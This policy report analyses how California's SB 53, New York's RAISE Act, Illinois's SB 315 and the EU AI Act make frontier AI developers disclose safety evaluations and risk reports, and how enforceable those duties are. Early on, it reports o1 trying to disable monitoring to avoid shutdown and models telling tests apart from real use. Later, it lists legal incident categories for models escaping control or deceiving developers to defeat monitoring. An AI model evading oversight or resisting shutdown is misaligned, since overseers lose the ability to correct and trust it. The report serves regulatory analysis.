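# Enforceable transparency duties for AI developers' safety evaluations and risk reports

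## What are safety evaluations and risk reports, and when is a duty to publish them enforceable?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of what they find. They began publishing voluntarily, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now legally require parts of this practice from frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models with more computing power than a threshold in the law. In California, for example, the heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeds a set amount. How enforceable such a duty is depends on the law's wording and on who can check a published claim and go to court over it.

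### Safety evaluations and the documents that report them

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards hold. In one such test, evaluators gave OpenAI's model o1 a goal, along with signs that they were monitoring its actions and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. o1 tried to switch off the monitoring in 5% of cases, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

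That figure means little alone. A reader would also want to know how the evaluators set up the scenario, how often they ran it and which version of the model they tested. Evaluators have no settled method, and Bommasani and colleagues call current techniques nascent and ad hoc. The problem has grown since they wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is a different finding from observing it, or from testing for it and finding nothing. A developer that blurs these findings can mislead readers without inventing any results.

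Developers publish their findings and plans in several kinds of document. A transparency report, which developers often call a system card or model card, accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report gives a developer's assessment of the severe risks its models pose, with supporting evidence and reasoning. A frontier AI framework (the European term is Safety and Security Framework) sets out in advance how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The common components include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting deployment.

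Anthropic's documents from early 2025, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, show how a framework and system cards work together. The framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons of mass destruction. The system cards recorded how close each model came to needing those safeguards and what the company did about it. In the card for Claude 3.7, published that February, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need them. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

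### From promises to statutes

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. The companies agreed to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer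 scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed them in the government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, including ten of the sixteen Seoul signatories. METR had earlier mentioned that two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, had similar documents. The remaining four (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on the list. Even if some of these four published something that METR did not count, nobody was responsible for judging whether it was sufficient.

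California's bill SB 1047 would have gone much further than requiring publication. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit their safeguards to outside auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, did not consider where a system was used, and lacked a basis in empirical analysis. He did not object to legal force as such, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

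Newsom asked three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of what California should do instead, and their group published the California report in June 2025. A narrower bill, SB 53, followed that September and relies mainly on disclosure. The legislature explained in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become "mandatory, standardized, and objective". New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the European Union created comparable duties through its AI Act. But Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary as of February 2026.

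### Why make developers disclose?

Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill. They begin their argument for disclosure with the claim that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do but publish little of it. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored fourteen major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

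The tobacco and oil industries offer a warning. Tobacco companies had internal research confirming that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Oil companies modelled global warming with some accuracy from the late 1960s but told the public that the science was speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after its task force had heard that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The truth came out late in both cases. In the tobacco case it came out mostly through litigation, which cost the companies $200 billion or more over 25 years. The comparison is not meant to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

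They also expect developers to benefit. Much of the information already exists inside the company, so publishing it is cheap, and a firm with good safety practices could use a verified record to reduce its exposure to lawsuits. These expectations are less well supported than the historical cases. The report acknowledges that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure, and it takes seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure becomes a substitute for change. In response, it proposes a "trust but verify" approach in which developers describe their own models, since they know them best, and independent parties test the descriptions.

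The history of tobacco regulation supports verifying disclosures more strongly than it supports publishing them. From 1966, American law required each cigarette packet to carry one line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies met this duty to publish, but they kept their research to themselves and went on disputing the science in public. The public was still badly informed because the law required too little disclosure and did nothing about what the companies said elsewhere.

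### Four duties

Transparency laws can impose at least four obligations on developers: to publish, to include certain information, to be accurate, and to follow their own frameworks. Discussions of these laws often fail to distinguish between the four.

Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework and, with more work, whether it contains everything on the statutory list. Checking whether the text is true requires comparing it with test records held inside the company. The duty to follow one's own framework concerns conduct, which is judged against the published text. A company breaches that duty if, for instance, it skips a test it had promised to run.

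SB 53's penalty clause treats making a false or misleading statement and failing to follow one's own framework as distinct violations. A company could break its framework by skipping a required test but admit this in its report, or it could run every test and then mislead the public by overstating the results. The clause combines failing to publish a document and publishing one without the required contents into a single violation, the failure to publish "a compliant document".

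If a law holds developers to their own frameworks, a developer that promises "appropriate testing" has almost nothing to breach, while one that promises a named test with a numerical threshold gives critics a clear standard to check it against. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. Under such a law, developers that write precise commitments take on more legal risk than those that write vague ones, unless the rules on contents force everyone to be specific.

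### What an enforceable duty needs

A duty of this kind is enforceable only if the law specifies six things: who is bound, what they must disclose, what standard of truth applies, how someone can check, who can act on a breach, and what remedy follows. The Seoul commitments named the companies and described fairly fully what they would publish. They also anticipated that companies would share more detail with their home governments, but they left out the other elements.

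A hypothetical developer writes in its transparency report, "Outside experts tested the model before release and found that it gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon." The developer paid the experts, who had two days with an earlier version of the model. In one of their four exercises, novices who used the model did clearly better than novices who had only a search engine.

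If a law binds only companies that train models above a threshold of computing power, it doesn't stop a company whose model falls just below the threshold from publishing a false statement about its safety evaluations. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Bommasani and colleagues accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary and recommend that governments keep the power to revise them.

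If a law doesn't list what a report must contain, a developer can leave out biological weapons altogether, which is easier than writing a misleading sentence about them. Or it can report an outside evaluation without disclosing that it paid the evaluators and gave them two days. Bommasani and colleagues want reports to state how long outside evaluators had, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. Otherwise, readers may mistake a brief test for an assurance of safety.

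Whether the word "meaningful" breaches the duty depends on the law's standard of truth. If the law sets no standard, the developer meets its duty by publishing the sentence, true or not. If the law forbids only outright falsehood, the developer can reply that three of the four exercises showed nothing and that "meaningful" is a matter of judgement. A broader ban on materially false or misleading statements covers any statement that is untrue, or true but likely to mislead, on a point that would matter to the reader's judgement. The missing fourth exercise is such a point. Even then, the developer may have a defence under California's law, whose good-faith exception covers wrong statements that were honest and reasonable when made. The dispute would then be about what the people who wrote the sentence knew about the fourth exercise.

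Nobody outside the company can know about that exercise without a way to check. Independent researchers could try to repeat the work on the released model, but Bommasani and colleagues found that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, under threat of a ban or legal action. An official with a right to see the test records would quickly find the discrepancy. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the lack of such a check its main complaint about the California law. It argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 at federal level, so it had reason to stress the law's faults, but the law does lack this check. The committee's amendments of July 2025 included yearly outside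 audits from 2030, and the enacted text has none.

Suppose an employee reveals the fourth exercise. Even if users, rival companies and campaigners all know that the sentence is misleading, this makes no legal difference unless one of them, or a public authority, has the right to act. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the statute's penalty, so a decision by that office not to sue would end enforcement under that law. Allowing private lawsuits helps only plaintiffs with standing, which requires an injury that a court can remedy. A person who merely read a misleading sentence about biological weapons will struggle to show such an injury.

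The law must also give the court a remedy to order. A fine punishes the developer, but the inaccurate statement stays on the website unless the court can also order a correction. A correction fixes the record, but it may come months after customers and officials relied on the original, and it costs the company almost nothing. If the law provides neither remedy, the developer can lose the case and leave its report unchanged.

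## What do California, New York and Illinois require, and what do they punish?

New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), so the three laws cover the same companies and dangers and forbid the same kinds of false statement. They differ in which officials receive information, how quickly they receive it, and the penalty for a second offence. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, and until then only California's Attorney General can sue a developer under such a law.

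### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour). A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little does not. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in 2027.

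Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
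- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. A developer does not breach SB 53 by publishing a false figure for how often its chatbot encourages self-harm, or for racial bias in its answers, though it may break other laws.

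### What developers must publish or send to the state

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards when a model reaches them, uses outside assessors, protects model weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a developer that rarely uses outside assessors could meet that requirement by saying so.

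The developer must comply with its framework and review it at least once a year. The statute does not stop a developer from loosening a commitment, but the developer must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For up to a month, the developer may therefore be working under rules that the public has not seen. If the Attorney General accused it of skipping a test during that month, the developer could answer that it had already dropped the requirement.

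Frontier developers must publish the transparency report no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report has seven items, none of which concerns danger: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

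A developer can put all this in its system card. The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, and it encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practice. The summaries cover the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so a framework with few tests leads to a short report, and both documents can comply.

These reports cover only models that a company releases to others. For models in internal use, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September 2025 analysis that the most serious risks may appear well before release. That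 is a good reason to require the summaries, and also a reason to regret that nobody outside the state government will read them.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
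- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Under the first item, a developer whose weights a foreign government has copied has nothing to report until somebody is hurt. Frontier developers of any size must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report yearly on these incidents to the Legislature and the Governor, in anonymised and aggregated form, so the reports will not show which developer had which incident.

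### Redactions and the ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General can demand that version in a lawsuit, but SB 53 gives no official a standing right to read it, so it does not help the Attorney General decide whether to sue. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request it.

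A separate, two-part prohibition covers accuracy. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Neither part mentions transparency reports, so on a plain reading both apply equally to a system card, a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature.

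The Legislature then exempted any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so to qualify, a developer must have been both honest and reasonable. The hypothetical developer reported no "meaningful help" with biological weapons although one of four exercises had shown some. If the employee who wrote that sentence had seen the contrary result and hidden it, the statement was not made in good faith. If the employee sincerely believed the sentence but had never opened the results, a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish without looking. The statute does not define "good faith" or "reasonable", or specify whether the developer must prove that the exemption applies or the Attorney General must prove that it does not.

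New York's lawmakers took the word "objective" from California's findings, but neither state made objectivity a duty. A report that emphasizes one side, or that only specialists can understand, breaks neither law unless it contains a materially misleading statement.

### What the penalty reaches

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General may sue to recover the penalty.

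Both penalty provisions are narrower than the duties they enforce. If the hypothetical developer had revenue of $300 million last year, its sentence about biological weapons would still violate SB 53, because that part of the ban applies to every frontier developer. But the penalty applies only to large ones, so the Attorney General could not collect it. The same is true if the company never publishes its seven-item report or conceals a critical safety incident. The Assembly committee described the two tiers as keeping all frontier developers under baseline requirements, but SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers that violate them.

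A smaller developer's false statement goes unpunished under SB 53 itself, but it may still be punishable under other Californian law. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The obvious statute to use is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general, because a statement that SB 53 forbids is on its face unlawful. A developer would probably reply that the Legislature chose whom to penalise and that a court should not undo that choice by applying another statute. The clause preserving other remedies weakens that reply but does not defeat it.

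The penalty is small for the companies it does reach. One million dollars is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a developer repeats one misleading sentence in a system card, a press release and a speech, the statute leaves unclear whether that is one violation or three.

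The clause also provides no remedy except money, so a court cannot use it to order a developer to correct its report or publish a missing one. The omission looks deliberate, because elsewhere in the bill the Legislature authorised court orders to protect employees who report dangers or violations. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek court orders against developers, along with damages. To have a misleading report corrected, California would again have to use another law or persuade the company to settle.

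### What the bill lost before passage

Much of this weakness dates from a single round of amendments. Senator Scott Wiener's bill changed on 5 September 2025, and Newsom signed it 24 days later. The Assembly committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and listed them. Those that bear on enforcement were:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The ban on false or misleading statements gained its good-faith exception.
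- The yearly outside audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Risk assessments for internally used models became confidential summaries instead of public disclosures.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
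- Contractors lost the protection that employees kept when they report wrongdoing.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil-society, labour and AI safety groups supported it. The committee cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments.

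Some of these changes weakened the bill more than others. The good-faith exception is defensible because evaluation methods are immature, and a developer that risked a fine for every honest mistake would have a reason to publish as little as the law allows. The tenfold cut in the penalty is harder to justify on that ground, since the exception already protects honest developers. The new revenue threshold relieves mid-sized companies of paperwork, but it also exempts them from the penalty. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million, which the earlier threshold would have covered, no longer faces the penalty.

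With the Attorney General's rulemaking removed, the Department of Technology must instead review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. These recommendations are not binding, and the first are due by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services may make regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

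The evidence that California did not amend SB 53 in 2026 is indirect. The codified penalty clause took effect in January exactly as the Legislature had passed it. In July, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compared the three states' laws and still described California's as having no audit requirement. But it was published before California's legislative session ended in August, so it does not rule out a late amendment.

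### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted at the time that the Governor's press release gave figures of $1 million and $3 million, a sign that amendments were coming. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the original text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. They also removed a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill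 8828*, 2026).

New York thus cut its maximum first penalty by the same factor as California, from the same starting amount. SB 1047 had set similar maximums by capping fines at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first offence and 30% for repeats. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so those caps started at $10 million and $30 million. However, the fines were for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, not for misleading documents.

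The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions, report contents, redaction rule, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception almost word for word. But it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten framework topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This small change could matter in court, because a vague paragraph that complies in California could make the framework noncompliant in New York. The "in detail" requirement doesn't apply to the summaries in transparency reports, which can give as little detail as in California.

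The larger difference is that the amended Act creates a dedicated regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares. Developers send the office incident reports within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. They also send it summaries of internal-use risk every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, the developer chooses the schedule and informs the state. The office must consider passing what it receives to the Attorney General, who can sue.

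The office can also write rules. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists this power among the Act's main features. The office was new and had no rules in place when Hochul signed the amendment. If it specifies what a compliant framework or summary must contain, New York could have much more precise duties than California without passing another law. Otherwise, what developers must include will depend mostly on how the words "in detail" are interpreted.

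Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office. It identifies the company, its addresses, three contact people and its main owners. The company must renew it every two years or when something material changes. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

The office can penalise breaches of this filing duty without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it can impose $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file, according to the codified text on the New York State Senate's website, and it can also penalise false information in the statement. The office can therefore punish a developer for giving a false address, but a false published claim about biological weapons leads to a penalty only if the Attorney General decides to sue. The drafting is also flawed, because the daily penalty applies to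 anyone operating a "large frontier model", which the Act never defines, although it defines a large frontier developer.

The codified penalty clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), covers the same four violations as California's: missing or deficient documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The Attorney General can recover up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only large developers are liable, which leaves the same gap for smaller ones as in California. The clause states that the RAISE Act creates no right for private parties to sue, but, as in California, a separate section preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A private plaintiff must therefore sue under another statute, and the Act does not remove that option.

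### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, returns to California's weaker verb, so a framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. Unlike California's law, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and it requires them to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format will make it easier to compare what a developer reports about successive models, or what different developers report about the same danger, but it cannot show whether a reported result is true.

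The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its ban on misleading statements and its requirements for transparency and incident reports, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise assessments made under its framework even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

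The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the Act. Frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the agency and the Attorney General, so the official who can sue learns of them directly. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and may forward them. Direct reporting to the Attorney General matters for accuracy as well as safety, because an incident report can show that a published claim is false. If a developer tells the public that its monitoring catches deceptive behaviour, then reports that a model deceived it for weeks, the Illinois Attorney General will be able to compare the two statements.

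Large developers must register with the agency each year from January 2027 and pay for administering the Act. Illinois has copied New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for companies that fail to register or leave false information uncorrected, as well as the undefined term "large frontier model". The agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders who suspect that a company has ignored the law can check whether it is listed. In California, they would have to work out the company's revenue and use of computing power themselves.

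One provision could eventually leave the Illinois Act with little force. All three states let developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own if an official accepts it as equivalent. In California and New York, doing so satisfies only the incident-reporting duties. In Illinois, it counts as complying with the whole Act "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard. A developer might argue that this also releases it from the rules on frameworks and reports, though the qualifying words suggest a narrower reading. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits, so the question will not arise unless the federal government writes one.

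The penalties match New York's: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to obtain an audit is an additional violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the money goes to an Attorney General's fund. Here too, only large developers are liable. The Act creates no private right to sue and leaves other laws intact.

### The three laws together

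From 2027, a large developer that publishes one misleading system card could face action from the Attorneys General of all three states. The penalty clauses give no credit for a fine paid in another state, so the combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the first-violation maximum would be 0.6% of revenue. A smaller frontier developer that published the same card would owe nothing under any of the three laws. The table compares the laws with the six parts of an enforceable duty.

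| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| **What they must disclose** | Framework, transparency reports; confidential internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | Same documents, with the framework "in detail"; incidents within 72 hours; registration | Same documents as California, with machine-readable summaries; framework from 2028; incidents within 72 hours; registration |
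| **Standard of truth** | No materially false or misleading statements on catastrophic risk or the framework; good-faith exception | Same | Same |
| **How someone can check** | No audit or routine inspection; developers keep unredacted text for five years | No audit; a dedicated office receives confidential reports and can write rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028; public list of registered developers |
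| **Who can act on a breach** | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the office for registration breaches | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration breaches |
| **Remedy** | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for registration breaches | Same amounts as New York |

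## What does the European Union require, and how can it check?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, much of the information that California makes them publish. Unlike California, the EU also gives its regulator powers to check that information. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and propose fines far above those of any American state. The public has a right to see much less, and the Act contains no general ban on misleading people about a model's dangers.

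### Which models the Act covers, and what it asks of them

The duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have a transitional period, so Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) cautions that the developer's name alone is not enough to tell which rules apply.

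Article 53 applies to every company that puts such a model on the European market. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It has to give the technical documentation to the AI Office only on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

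Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk":

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it)
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The Act doesn't consider revenue, so the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue, to which no American penalty applies, has the full set of duties in Europe. The Act also covers a wider range of dangers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation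 and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Article 55 does not specify which tests are enough or what a report on them must contain. Independent experts supplied this detail in a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

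Under that chapter, a developer writes a Safety and Security Framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The developer also writes a Model Report for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and safeguards. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an official can see what the model did as well as its score. It must also include or link to any available reports by outside evaluators.

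Suppose the outside experts in the earlier biological-weapons example wrote up all four exercises, including the one in which the model helped novices. The AI Office would receive their report along with the developer's summary, and an official could compare the two in an afternoon.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but does not say that outsiders must do it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, goes further and describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code does ask for independent external evaluators, but it excuses a developer whose model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or who searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal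 testing satisfies the Act.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. Unlike California's rule, the five-day rule covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

Developers provide almost all of this information in confidence. They must send their documents through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality. The only document about a model that the Act itself requires every developer to publish is the summary of training content, which does not cover safety evaluations.

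The Code goes a little further. Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer makes the initial judgement of what is necessary, and the Code sets no publication date. A Model Report summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken its protections. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one.

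| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The document, on request | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | The published text | The published text |
| Safety and Security Framework | The unredacted text, under the Code | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full report, under the Code | A high-level summary, on the same condition |
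| Serious-incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, under the Code | Nothing |

A European who wants to read about a new model's tests will depend mostly on the transparency report that California requires on the day of release.

### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it must still comply with the Act. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55, while a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets one.

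Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any of the Code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories that August. Meta and the major Chinese developers still have to comply with Article 55, but they have not promised to send the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format, so the Office has to ask them for the information.

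### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

The first power, under Article 91, lets the AI Office request documents and information even when it does not suspect a breach. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a bad answer.

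If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts for the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses it access to a model, whereas before it could only request access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

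Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its basic duties or, where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These remedies are stronger than any in the three American laws, but they concern the model and the developer's legal duties. The Commission could use them to make a developer publish a missing summary of training content. Article 93 does not clearly let it order a developer to correct a misleading system card.

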